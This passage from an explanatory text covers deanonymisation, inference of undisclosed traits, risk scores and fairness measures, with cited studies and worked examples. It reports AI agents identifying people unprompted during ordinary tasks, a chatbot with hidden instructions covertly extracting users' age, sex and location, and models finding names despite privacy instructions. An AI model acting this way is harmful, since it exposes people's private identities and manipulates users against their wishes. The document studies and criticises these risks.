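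These attacks took expertise, and most of them needed data in neat columns. Language models have reduced the need for both. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated a version of the Netflix attack with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Each agent received a few slightly altered ratings and had to find the person who gave them among 1,000 users. With only two ratings, the GPT-5 agent succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% to 60% for the older method and 53% for the Claude 4.5 agent. With eight ratings, the older method and both agents succeeded at least 97% of the time, so the agents' main advantage when data was plentiful was that nobody had to design an attack for them.

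Ko and colleagues also gave an agent 40 search histories from a set that AOL released in 2006, choosing histories in which the searches repeatedly involved the same places, jobs or interests. The agent named ten people whose identities the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Agents sometimes identified people without being asked. In one set of 20 constructed cases, Claude 4.5 named the right person in 16 while doing an ordinary analysis task.

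Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models could link accounts from what people write. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a technology forum, and removed the links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The system then searched for each person's account among about 89,000. When the researchers set it to answer only when its confidence was very high, 99% of its answers were right and it found 45% of the accounts. An adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

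Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who publicly link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who are trying to hide. Everyone in this test also had an account to find, which is rarely true in practice. To see how much this mattered, the researchers split Reddit users' histories in two and supposed that only one person in 10,000 had a second half to find. They estimated that the models would still find about 9% of those people, with nine in ten answers correct. That compares well with Maria's 8% match, probably because years of comments supply far more clues than three fields.

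The models are much more likely to find people who have written more text. In a test that used only discussions of films, they found 3% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

Researchers have used published interviews to test whether people who really were anonymous can be identified. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) examined the whole set and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4% of the interviews. The rate is probably lower than in the first study because most of the professionals were not scientists describing published research.

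Since nobody outside Anthropic could be sure who the interviewees were, Wen and Li also created 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of them. Everyone in the test had a public web page, so the result is weak evidence of how often models could identify someone as private as Maria.

The results on defences probably apply more widely. Wen and Li masked names and similar details in a sample of interviews that the models had identified. At least one model still identified 85% of them. Telling the models to protect privacy worked better and cut average accuracy from 75% to 22%. But in 37% of the answers that withheld the name, the model had already found it while searching. Two of the five strongest set-ups used models that anyone can download and run, so safeguards at AI companies can prevent only some of these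 attacks.

### TransUnion and the watch list

A false link can do serious harm even when the method is simple. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went to a car dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife. The dealership ran a credit check, and the report from TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus, carried an alert that his name matched one on a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which FindLaw reproduces. A salesman refused to sell Ramirez the car, so his wife bought it in her own name. Ramirez later cancelled a trip to Mexico.

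TransUnion already knew about the problem from an earlier lawsuit. Sandra Cortez, born in 1944, had sued in 2005 because the company matched her to a Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in 1971. She won, and an appeals court called the failure to compare available birth dates "reprehensible". TransUnion then required names to match exactly and changed "match" to "potential match", but still didn't compare birth dates. With the invented figures in Maria's example, differing birth dates divide the odds of a match by about 33.

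Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court reduced to about $40 million. In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that most of them could not claim damages in federal court. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses during the seven months the case covered, and the Court accepted that this had harmed them in roughly the way defamation does. The other 6,332 had the same misleading alert in their files, but nobody had shown that a business received it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh compared them to someone insulted in a letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer.

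The comparison fits a credit bureau badly, because a credit bureau's business is selling reports from its files. The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion had probably sent out many of the 6,332 reports at other times, since people usually ask for their own file when they are about to borrow or buy something. The Court called this a serious argument but found the evidence too weak. Under its reasoning, people must prove who received their data, even though the company is much better placed to know. They can still ask a court to stop a future disclosure, but only if the risk is imminent and substantial.

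Some groups run a higher risk of false links than others. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explained why in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021). In the US, 26 surnames cover a quarter of the Hispanic population, compared with 319 for a quarter of the non-Hispanic white population. The Bureau cited an estimate that more than 25,000 people in the country are called Maria Garcia. If Maria's surname were Garcia, u for her surname would be about 0.003 instead of 0.001, and the 8% chance that the missed bill was hers would fall to about 3%.

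The CFPB concluded that matching by name alone violates the legal duty to use reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy". It cited a 2018 case in which the FTC accused RealPage, a tenant-screening company, of requiring an exact match only on an applicant's last name. First names and birth dates needed only to be similar, and some applicants' reports included other people's criminal records. The CFPB withdrew its opinion in May 2025, but the duty remains because it comes from a law Congress passed in 1970.

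## How models infer what a person never disclosed

Suppose Maria smokes. She buys her cigarettes with cash at a kiosk and has never mentioned them to the supermarket. The supermarket can still make a guess, because other customers have told it whether they smoke. It would work roughly like this:

1. The supermarket picks out customers who have disclosed the trait, for example in a health survey in its app. Their answers are the labels.
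2. It trains a model to find which traces go with the answer "yes". Smokers might buy more lighters, mints and energy drinks than other people.
3. It tests the model on customers who also answered the survey but whom it left out of the training.
4. It runs the model on everyone else, including Maria.

The result is an *inference*, a guess about something Maria never disclosed. She can't prevent it by keeping quiet, because the model uses only her shopping and other people's answers. The traces can also come from other people. Some studies collected in *Privacy in targeted advertising on mobile devices* inferred sensitive traits from social links and group memberships, so a person's friendships can reveal a trait she never disclosed.

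The test in step 3 covers only people who answered the survey. People who hide their smoking may shop differently from people who admit it, and the supermarket can't check this without finding out who is hiding it. An accuracy figure from such a test may therefore not hold for the people who most want privacy.

### Facebook Likes

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) gave the best-known demonstration of the method in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. They used data from 58,466 American volunteers who had installed a Facebook app called myPersonality. The data included each volunteer's profile details and Likes, which are clicks that show approval of a page about a band, a brand or an idea. For some volunteers, it also included survey answers and psychological test results.

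The data formed a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell contained 1 if the user had clicked that Like and 0 otherwise. The average user had clicked about 170, so more than 99% of the cells were zeros. A model with a separate weight for every column would have had too little data to estimate most of the weights.

Kosinski and his co-authors therefore compressed the table with a technique called singular-value decomposition. It finds combinations of Likes that tend to occur together and records how strongly each user fits each combination. They kept the 100 most important combinations, which reduced each user's row to 100 numbers, C₁ to C₁₀₀. (They kept only 30 for a few traits that they knew for fewer users.) They then fitted a regression, which gives each number a weight:

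age = α + β₁C₁ + β₂C₂ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀

For traits with two possible values, they used logistic regression, which replaces age on the left side of the equation with log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the user has the trait. They always tested the model on users left out of the training.

| Trait | Source of the label | Result (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| African American or white | Profile picture, judged by eye | 0.95 |
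| Male or female | Facebook profile | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight, among men | "Interested in" field of the profile | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | Facebook profile | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | Facebook profile | 0.82 |
| Gay or straight, among women | "Interested in" field of the profile | 0.75 |
| Parents stayed together until the user was 21 | Survey | 0.60 |

Few of the clues were obvious. Fewer than 5% of the users labelled gay had clicked on explicitly gay pages, so the model relied on weaker but more common signs, such as liking Britney Spears. One of the best predictors of high intelligence was liking curly fries. A user who wanted to hide a trait would not have known which clicks to avoid.

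### What an AUC of 0.88 means

The paper's abstract reports that the model distinguishes gay men from straight men "in 88% of cases". This figure is an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.88, not the share of men classified correctly. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen gay man a higher score than a randomly chosen straight man. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

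The eight tenants used earlier to score Maria show the difference. Three of them fell behind with the rent and five did not, which makes 15 pairs of one tenant who fell behind and one who didn't. The crude scoring method ranks ten pairs correctly, ties on four and gets one wrong. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of 12/15, or 0.80. The same scores classify six of the eight tenants correctly with a threshold of 0.5 and five with a threshold of 0.7, but the AUC stays at 0.80 because it doesn't depend on a threshold.

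AUC measures how often a model gives the higher score to the gay man in a pair of one gay and one straight man, but people who use the model in practice don't get such pairs. In the Facebook data, 4.3% of the men were labelled gay, so a program that called every man straight would have classified 95.7% of them correctly, even though its AUC would be only 0.5. If the scores of gay and straight men follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.88 can classify about 80% of each group correctly. Most of the men it called gay would still be straight, because there are so many more straight men.

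### Audiences that nobody has to name

The 100 numbers for each Facebook user are an early example of a *learned representation*, a list of numbers that summarises a person's traces. A company can use such lists to predict traits or to find people who resemble each other. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes a more elaborate version called life2vec, which treats the jobs, pay, addresses and diagnoses in a Danish resident's official records as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a sentence as a sequence of words. It then condenses the sequence into 280 numbers. These numbers depend on the task, so a person has one set for predicting death and another for predicting a move.

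Advertising platforms build *look-alike audiences* by finding users who resemble a known group. For example, a debt-advice firm uploads a list of its customers. The platform finds those customers among its own users, often by matching hashed email addresses, and trains a model to pick out other users with similar traces. It then shows the firm's ads to the most similar users.

Maria could be one of them. Neither company has written "in debt" in her file, so she has no such entry to find or correct. The platform has computed only that she resembles people who sought advice about debt.

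### Inference from ordinary text

To infer a trait, the methods described so far need data on many people for whom that trait is already known. A language model can often do without this data, because its training text contains a great deal about how different people write and live. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who complains online about getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 correctly inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

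Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles and labelled them by hand for eight attributes, including age, location, income and relationship status. GPT-4's first guess matched 85.5% of the labels. It was right about sex 98% of the time, location 86% and income 63%. It cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and took far less time.

The right answers in this test were the researchers' own judgements, since nobody asked the Reddit users. The researchers counted only labels of which they were at least "quite certain", about two of the eight attributes per profile. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could read clues nearly as well as a careful person, not that it could work out 85% of the facts about a typical user.

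GPT-4 still got the writer's location right about 55% of the time after Staab and colleagues had run the comments through commercial software that blanks out places, ages, dates and similar details. Larger models did better than smaller ones throughout the main test, so current models, which are much more capable than GPT-4, can probably do at least as well.

A later study, *Large language models predict cognition and education*, compared what models inferred from essays by people born in Britain in 1958 with information collected independently of the essays. The models predicted cognitive ability and education nearly as well as genetic data and expert assessments did, or better. The study acknowledges that these writers may differ from people who grow up today.

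Conversations with chatbots may reveal more than essays or forum posts, because people explain their problems in detail. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) found that one conversation was enough to infer up to 15 of 21 attributes correctly, including demographic, economic and clinical ones, without tricking the user into revealing them. A typical conversation reveals less, but Maria's question about her missed phone bill could easily reveal that she works nights and has just moved, even if she leaves out her name.

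A chatbot's operator could also steer the conversation to draw out personal details. Staab and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate both a friendly chatbot and its users. The chatbot had hidden instructions to find out how old users were, what sex they were and where they lived, while the users had instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot still guessed correctly 59% of the time.

Messages that AI assistants write for people may also reveal the sender's private attributes. *InferPriv* (2026) tests this risk by giving a model a single outgoing message and asking for up to three guesses about those attributes. A request for a ground-floor flat, for instance, might suggest a disability. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) cites research in which models inferred sensitive attributes from images that users supplied.

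### How good are the brokers' guesses?

Acxiom and other data brokers sell thousands of such inferences, but outside tests suggest that the inferences are often poor. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) examined more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers, each a set of internet users who supposedly shared an attribute. The attributes were simple: age, gender, and an interest in sports, travel or fitness, according to INFORMS's *Researchers Lift the Curtain Behind the Black Box of Data Broker Records*.

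According to a summary in *Frontier Papers*, an automated advertising campaign reached its target group only 59% of the time in one test. In another, the brokers correctly identified members of the target group 24.4% of the time on average, compared with 26.5% for picking people at random.

Kosinski et al.'s Facebook study predicted gender with an AUC of 0.93, using a long list of Likes for each volunteer, and each list was linked to a known person. Brokers struggle more with gender because they may have only scattered browsing records from a laptop that a couple shares. A broker's model could correctly infer that a woman visited a website, and the broker could still attach the inference to her husband.

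In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) ran five field tests with 15 data brokers and found that a profile's accuracy depended mainly on who was being profiled. Brokers were more likely to have profiles of better-off people, and those profiles were more likely to be right.

### Predicting what will happen to someone

Whether Maria smokes is a fact about her now, but a letting agent wants to predict what she will do next year. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the largest early test of such predictions, the Fragile Families Challenge. The challenge used a study of 4,242 families with children born in large US cities around 2000. Researchers had collected 12,942 variables about each family by the time the child was nine.

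The organisers gave participants these variables, plus the outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. A total of 160 teams then tried to predict the outcomes for the others. There were six: the child's grades and "grit" (perseverance), the family's material hardship, eviction, and whether the main caregiver had been laid off or had taken part in job training. The organisers scored the predictions with R²:

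R² = 1 − (model's squared errors) / (squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

R² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average. The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, including eviction. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winning models. The teams' predictions were also closer to one another than to the actual outcomes, which suggests that a more sophisticated method would not have helped much.

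The eviction result is a good reason to ask a tenant-screening company for evidence that its scores work. It doesn't show that such scores are useless, because they usually predict less than six years ahead and may draw on payment records that the survey lacked.

The six outcomes might also have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, checked this by predicting 484 outcomes from the same study, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. The best-predicted outcomes were mostly things that change slowly or predictably, such as the teenager's height (0.62) and the caregiver's household income (0.53). A model given only the teenager's sex and height percentile at age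 nine predicted height nearly as well as the chosen model.

Life events can be hard to predict even when modern machine-learning models train on records of millions of people rather than a few thousand families. In *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) asked 147 researchers to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. Some teams could train on government records of about four million people. The best model with these records identified 64% of the people who had a child, and 55% of the people it picked out had one. A life2vec-type model and a language model trained on the records both did slightly worse than an older method that combines many decision trees. Adding people to the training data beyond about 100,000 helped very little.

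The best model trained on a survey of fewer than 1,000 people did better. It found 66% of the people who had a child, and 91% of those it picked out had one. Births were more common in the survey group, which explains part of the gap. But the survey also asked people whether they wanted a child, which the government records did not show. Asking people what they intend can work better than inferring it from a huge file, and a model that used only this answer did at least as well as 62% of the models submitted for the survey.

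### What life2vec's accuracy means

Savcisens and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that with sufficiently detailed data, "accurate individual predictions are indeed possible". Their model, life2vec, became famous for predicting with 78.8% accuracy whether someone would die within four years. To correct the news coverage, the group behind the model explained that this figure comes from a test sample adjusted to contain equal numbers of people who died and people who survived (Social Complexity Lab, 2023). In the real population aged 35 to 65, more than 95% survived, so a program that always predicted survival would have been right that often.

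The adjustment is legitimate because it stops a useless program from looking good, but 78.8% isn't the chance that a prediction about a particular Dane is right. According to the study, life2vec did significantly better than assuming everyone survives, and it beat the earlier methods by 11% on the preprint's measure. But Matthew Salganik, who led the Fragile Families Challenge, said in Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* that it was hard to determine exactly how well the model did.

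Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) have since obtained a stronger result with the same sequence-based approach. In *LifeSentence*, they trained a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. The model correctly predicted the type of a person's next recorded event 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best older method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%.

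This is a real improvement, especially in timing. But some events almost always follow others, as the end of military service follows its start, and predicting these correctly is little evidence that a model can predict the less certain events in a person's life. The task is also to predict which event comes next, given that one does, whereas a letting agent wants to know whether a tenant will fall behind on rent at all.

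### Why traits are easier than outcomes

Part of the contrast comes from how researchers report their results. Kosinski and his co-authors reported the accuracy of personality predictions as a correlation, *r*. For openness to experience it was 0.43, close to the 0.50 correlation between people's scores when they take the same short test twice. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) also reports a correlation of 0.43 for income. Squaring a correlation makes it roughly comparable with R², and 0.43 squared is about 0.18. The best prediction of grades in the Fragile Families Challenge had an R² of 0.19. Although 0.43 looks more impressive, openness and income were about as hard to predict from Facebook as grades were from the survey.

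For traits such as gender and ethnicity, the difference is real. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, explain it by splitting a model's average squared error into two parts:

prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for people with the same features. More data or a better method can reduce it. Irreducible error is the variation among those people. Ana, Ben and Chloe had the same features as Maria, but Ana and Ben fell behind with the rent and Chloe did not. Even if 0.67 were exactly the right average for tenants like them, Ben and Chloe would still get the same prediction.

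To find out where irreducible error comes from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the Fragile Families study. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He had spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it, and his grades recovered. The data used to predict his grades ended when he was nine, so they could not have included this.

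Gender has usually shaped someone's behaviour for years before a company collects the traces, so the traces contain many signs of it. Whether someone will pay next year's rent depends partly on events that haven't happened yet, such as an illness or a lost job. Some of the uncertainty is due to chance. Sivak and colleagues simulated the chance involved in conception and pregnancy and found that it would prevent even an ideal model from predicting births perfectly. The best real models still performed well below that limit, so better data or methods could improve them.

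### Exposure and mistreatment

A correct inference can harm a person by *exposure*, when someone else learns what that person chose to keep private. Kosinski and colleagues cite a large US retailer that used shopping records to predict which customers were pregnant and sent them offers. In his 2012 report on the case, the journalist Charles Duhigg described a father who complained about baby coupons addressed to his teenage daughter and later learned that she was pregnant. This story rests on a store employee's account, but the retailer's prediction programme is well documented.

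A wrong inference harms people by *mistreatment*, when someone treats them as having a trait they don't have. For example, advertisers went on treating the expectant mother as a parent although her baby was never born. They were probably right about her pregnancy, but they wrongly assumed that a child followed. Mistreatment is more likely for poorer people because brokers' profiles of them are less accurate.

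More accurate models reduce mistreatment but reveal more of what people never disclosed. If an insurer bought the supermarket's guesses about smoking, a more accurate model would lead it to charge fewer non-smokers the higher price, but would also make it more likely to identify Maria as a smoker. Whether that is fair depends on what the insurer may lawfully ask, and the law on inferences is less settled than the law on data people hand over. The Social Complexity Lab argues that nobody should use life2vec for insurance, because insurance works by sharing risks among people who don't know which of them will fall ill.

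## How a profile becomes a score or a flag

A guess about Maria affects her only when someone acts on it. Few decision-makers will read her whole file, so organisations reduce it to a number or a warning on a screen. Some write the rules by hand, and others train a model to produce a score.

### The e-Borders programme

Amoore's *Data derivatives* (2011) bases its account of the data derivative on interviews with people who designed and ran e-Borders, a British programme that screened travellers entering and leaving the country. It describes how a team of mathematicians, software designers and officials worked out rules away from the border. The software applied these rules to bookings, payments and visa records, and a border guard saw the resulting flag.

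The rules had the form "if A and B, in association with C, then flag". In one of Amoore's examples, a rule flags a traveller who once stayed in Pakistan for over three months and whose flight was paid for by a third party. In another, a rule selects two passengers for questioning because they paid with the same credit card but are not sitting together. The rules rely only on association, so nobody has to know why these facts might be associated with danger.

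Amoore argues that officials who use a flag can lose sight of the records behind it, much as traders in financial derivatives can lose sight of the underlying assets. In 2006, traders kept trading derivatives linked to US mortgages as foreclosures rose. After a failed attempt to bomb a transatlantic flight on 25 December 2009, critics complained that officials had not connected the data, although the suspect's name was already on a watchlist.

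The owner of a financial derivative eventually learns whether the bet was good, because the derivative either pays out or doesn't. But if an officer turns a traveller away on the basis of a data derivative, nobody learns what the traveller would have done.

Amoore also found that the programme had no fixed definition of a normal traveller. Its deputy director told her that an anomaly was self-evident only "on this particular day, at this particular time, in this moment". A journey through several seaports, paid for in cash, looks suspicious until a customs officer realises that the traveller is a sailor going home after a contract. The designers wanted to automate this intuition. They kept adjusting the rules by asking officers, for example, what age range to use for a drug-smuggling route.

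The team used false alarms to refine its rules. One rule flagged one-way tickets that a third party had bought less than five days before departure. It produced clusters of false alarms on ski routes, because insurers buy such tickets to fly injured skiers home, so the team added the flight route to the rule. Amoore concludes that false alarms can never count as errors in such a system, since each one improves the rules.

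That seems right about the designers' attitude, but the team could fix the rule only because someone recognised the alarms as false. Injured skiers are easy to recognise because they mostly fly on a few routes and their insurer can explain the ticket. A traveller whose uncle bought her ticket might trigger the same rule, and the people who could change it might never hear about her case.

### Would collecting less data help?

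Privacy regulators often try to limit what authorities collect. A dispute over European passenger data sent to the US cut the number of data fields from 34 to 19, and Canada's privacy commissioner ruled that meal choices should be filtered out as "cultural indicators". Amoore thinks such limits fail to address the derivative. The designers told her that they threw most of the data away anyway and kept the rule, so she thinks it hardly matters any more what the authorities may collect.

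She is right that a flag can outlive the data behind it and that the remaining fields may produce much the same flag, but her claim goes too far. Software can't apply a rule about meals to a booking that doesn't mention a meal, and the team can't discover an association in data it never had. The team may find a substitute, such as the flight route, but a weaker substitute will flag different people. Limiting collection also prevents harms unrelated to flags, since nobody can leak or sell a record that doesn't exist. But it can't control the conclusions that officials draw from the remaining fields. To do that, a regulator would need to limit the rules themselves or what officers may do when a rule produces a flag.

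### From rules to scores

The e-Borders team chose its rules by discussion. A machine-learning model instead gets its rules from past cases. With invented weights, a tenant-screening model might treat Maria like this:

1. *Features.* She has missed a bill (1 for yes) and has lived at her address for less than a year (1 for yes).
2. *Weights.* Training has produced a starting value of −2.0, a weight of 1.2 for a missed bill and a weight of 0.9 for a short stay. Maria's total is −2.0 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 0.1.
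3. *Probability.* The formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Maria gets 0.52.
4. *Threshold.* The company flags everyone above 0.5.
5. *Action.* The letting agent sees "high risk" and offers the flat to someone else.

If Maria had stayed put for another four months, her total would have been −0.8 and her probability 0.31.

A *decision tree* sorts people with a series of yes-or-no questions instead of weights. The crude method that gave Maria 0.67 earlier was a decision tree with two questions. So two defensible methods can give the same person different scores. With a threshold of 0.6, the choice of method would decide whether Maria got the flat.

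A tool may display its prediction as a score on a scale rather than as a probability. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in Douglas County, Colorado, that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. It draws on 460 features, using a method that shrinks the weights of less useful ones towards zero, and displays a score from 1 to 20. Children with a score below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance, so even children with the highest score were more likely to stay at home than to be removed.

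The right threshold depends on how many cases the staff can handle and on whether it is worse to miss a case or to flag someone wrongly, so training the model doesn't determine it.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a welfare office pays benefits to 30,000 people, 2% of them wrongly. Its model flags 60% of the people paid wrongly and 8% of everyone else.

| | Paid wrongly | Paid correctly | Total |
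|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 360 | 2,352 | 2,712 |
| Not flagged | 240 | 27,048 | 27,288 |
| Total | 600 | 29,400 | 30,000 |

Only 360 of the 2,712 flags, about 13%, are correct. The *false positive rate* is 8%, because the model flags 2,352 of the 29,400 people whom the office paid correctly. The *false discovery rate* is 87%, because 2,352 of the 2,712 flags are wrong. Both rates are accurate, so an office defending its model and a critic can each quote the one that supports their case.

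The cause is the low *base rate*. There are 49 correctly paid people for every wrongly paid one, so a small error rate among the correctly paid produces more flags than a high success rate among the wrongly paid. If the office had paid 4% of people wrongly, the same model would correctly flag 720 people and wrongly flag 2,304, so about 24% of its flags would be right.

Even at 13%, the flags are useful, because checking 2,712 people at random would find about 54 wrong payments instead of 360. That may justify a polite letter asking for a payslip, but it can't justify stopping anyone's money before checking, since about seven in eight of the people affected would have been paid correctly.

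### Fair by which measure?

Now suppose that the office pays benefits to two groups of 30,000 people. It has paid 2% of the first group wrongly and 4% of the second, and the model catches 60% of wrong payments and wrongly flags 8% of the rest in both. Whether it treats the groups equally depends on the measure:

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate balance | The false positive rate and the share of true cases missed | Equal: 8% and 40% in both groups |
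| Predictive parity | The share of flags that are right | Unequal: 13% and 24% |
| Statistical parity | The share of the whole group that the model flags | Unequal: 9% and 10% |
| Calibration | The share of true cases among people with the same score | Unequal, if "flagged" and "not flagged" are the only scores |

Better engineering can't make all of these equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with one equation:

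FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of true cases that the model misses. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

In the welfare example, suppose the office requires 13% of flags to be correct in both groups, while the model still misses 40% of the true cases. The equation then gives a false positive rate of 16% in the second group. Correctly paid people in that group would be twice as likely to be flagged as those in the first. Chouldechova used the equation to explain a dispute over COMPAS, a US score for the risk of reoffending. Critics called COMPAS biased because of its error rates, while defenders called it fair because of its predictive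 parity.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores rather than flags. They asked for calibration within each group, for the same average score among people who have the characteristic whichever group they belong to, and for the same average score among people who don't have it. Call these two averages y and x. In a calibrated group, the average score of all members must equal the base rate:

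p·y + (1 − p)·x = p, and therefore x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p)

If x and y are the same in both groups, the left side of the second equation is too, so the base rates must be equal. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x is 0 and y is 1. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, so it also holds if a caseworker assigns them instead of a model.

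These theorems rule out complete equality, but they don't show that every gain on one measure must worsen another, and most real systems can probably still improve for everyone. If the welfare office found better features and halved the false positive rate to 4% in both groups, without missing more true cases, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 13% to 23% in the first group and from 24% to 38% in the second. Fewer people in each group would face a wrongful check, and the error rates would still be equal. The theorems also don't identify which measure matters most, a choice that Amsterdam faced when it tested a model for welfare applications. For someone wrongly accused of fraud, the false positive rate seems more important, because it is the chance that an honest person is flagged.

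Groups can also differ in how predictable they are. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that people in less predictable groups tend to get less extreme scores, so fewer of them cross a high threshold. That protects them if a flag leads to a fraud check but hurts them if it leads to extra medical care.

### When the label is wrong

All these measures compare the model's output with a recorded outcome, and the record may be wrong. The welfare office knows about a wrong payment only if someone has found it. If its inspectors had checked the second group twice as often as the first, the records could show base rates of 2% and 4% even if the true rates were the same.

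The best-documented case is a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. The hospital automatically enrolled patients in the top 3% of scores and asked doctors to consider anyone in the top 45%.

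The programme was meant for patients with complex health needs, but the algorithm was trained to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year. It was fair by that standard, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated how ill they were. They probably cost less because they faced more obstacles to getting care and had less reason to trust doctors.

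To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase shows how large the gap was, but no hospital could have achieved it, because the simulation used illnesses recorded after the algorithm made its predictions.

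A second experiment is a better guide to what a hospital could do. The researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data and changed only the label:

| Label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs found in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions found in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
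| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Having the model predict illness, measured by a count of conditions, instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. It also made the model somewhat worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding ill ones. Whether that is a loss depends on the programme's purpose. The count is imperfect because patients who rarely see a doctor will have fewer diagnoses, but blood tests and blood pressure readings confirmed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

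The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers then offered other developers free help removing bias, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study.

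Later work has made biased labels easier to detect. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method that needed data from only 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, to show that cost was a biased label and to pick a fairer one. But the method can only choose among labels that someone has recorded, which seriously limits it outside medicine. Police records, for example, contain arrests but no complete list of crimes.

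Allegheny County in Pennsylvania first used a child welfare model that predicted both whether someone would report a child again and whether the authorities would remove the child from home. It later stopped predicting repeat reports because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse, according to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Removal is more serious, but it is also a decision by the authorities. If they have removed some families' children too readily, a model trained on those decisions will give similar families high scores.

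### Why deleting a column isn't enough

The hospital algorithm's bias came through the cost label and the features that predicted cost, even though the algorithm did not use race as a feature. Similarly, deleting a protected characteristic often fails to prevent bias because training shifts the characteristic's influence to a proxy.

Suppose a screening company has records of 500 past tenants, of whom 100 had recently arrived in the country. Landlords recorded 30% of the new arrivals and 10% of the others as late payers, perhaps because they watched the new arrivals more closely. Within each group, landlords recorded late payment equally often for tenants with short and long address histories. But 80 of the 100 new arrivals had a short address history, compared with 80 of the 400 others.

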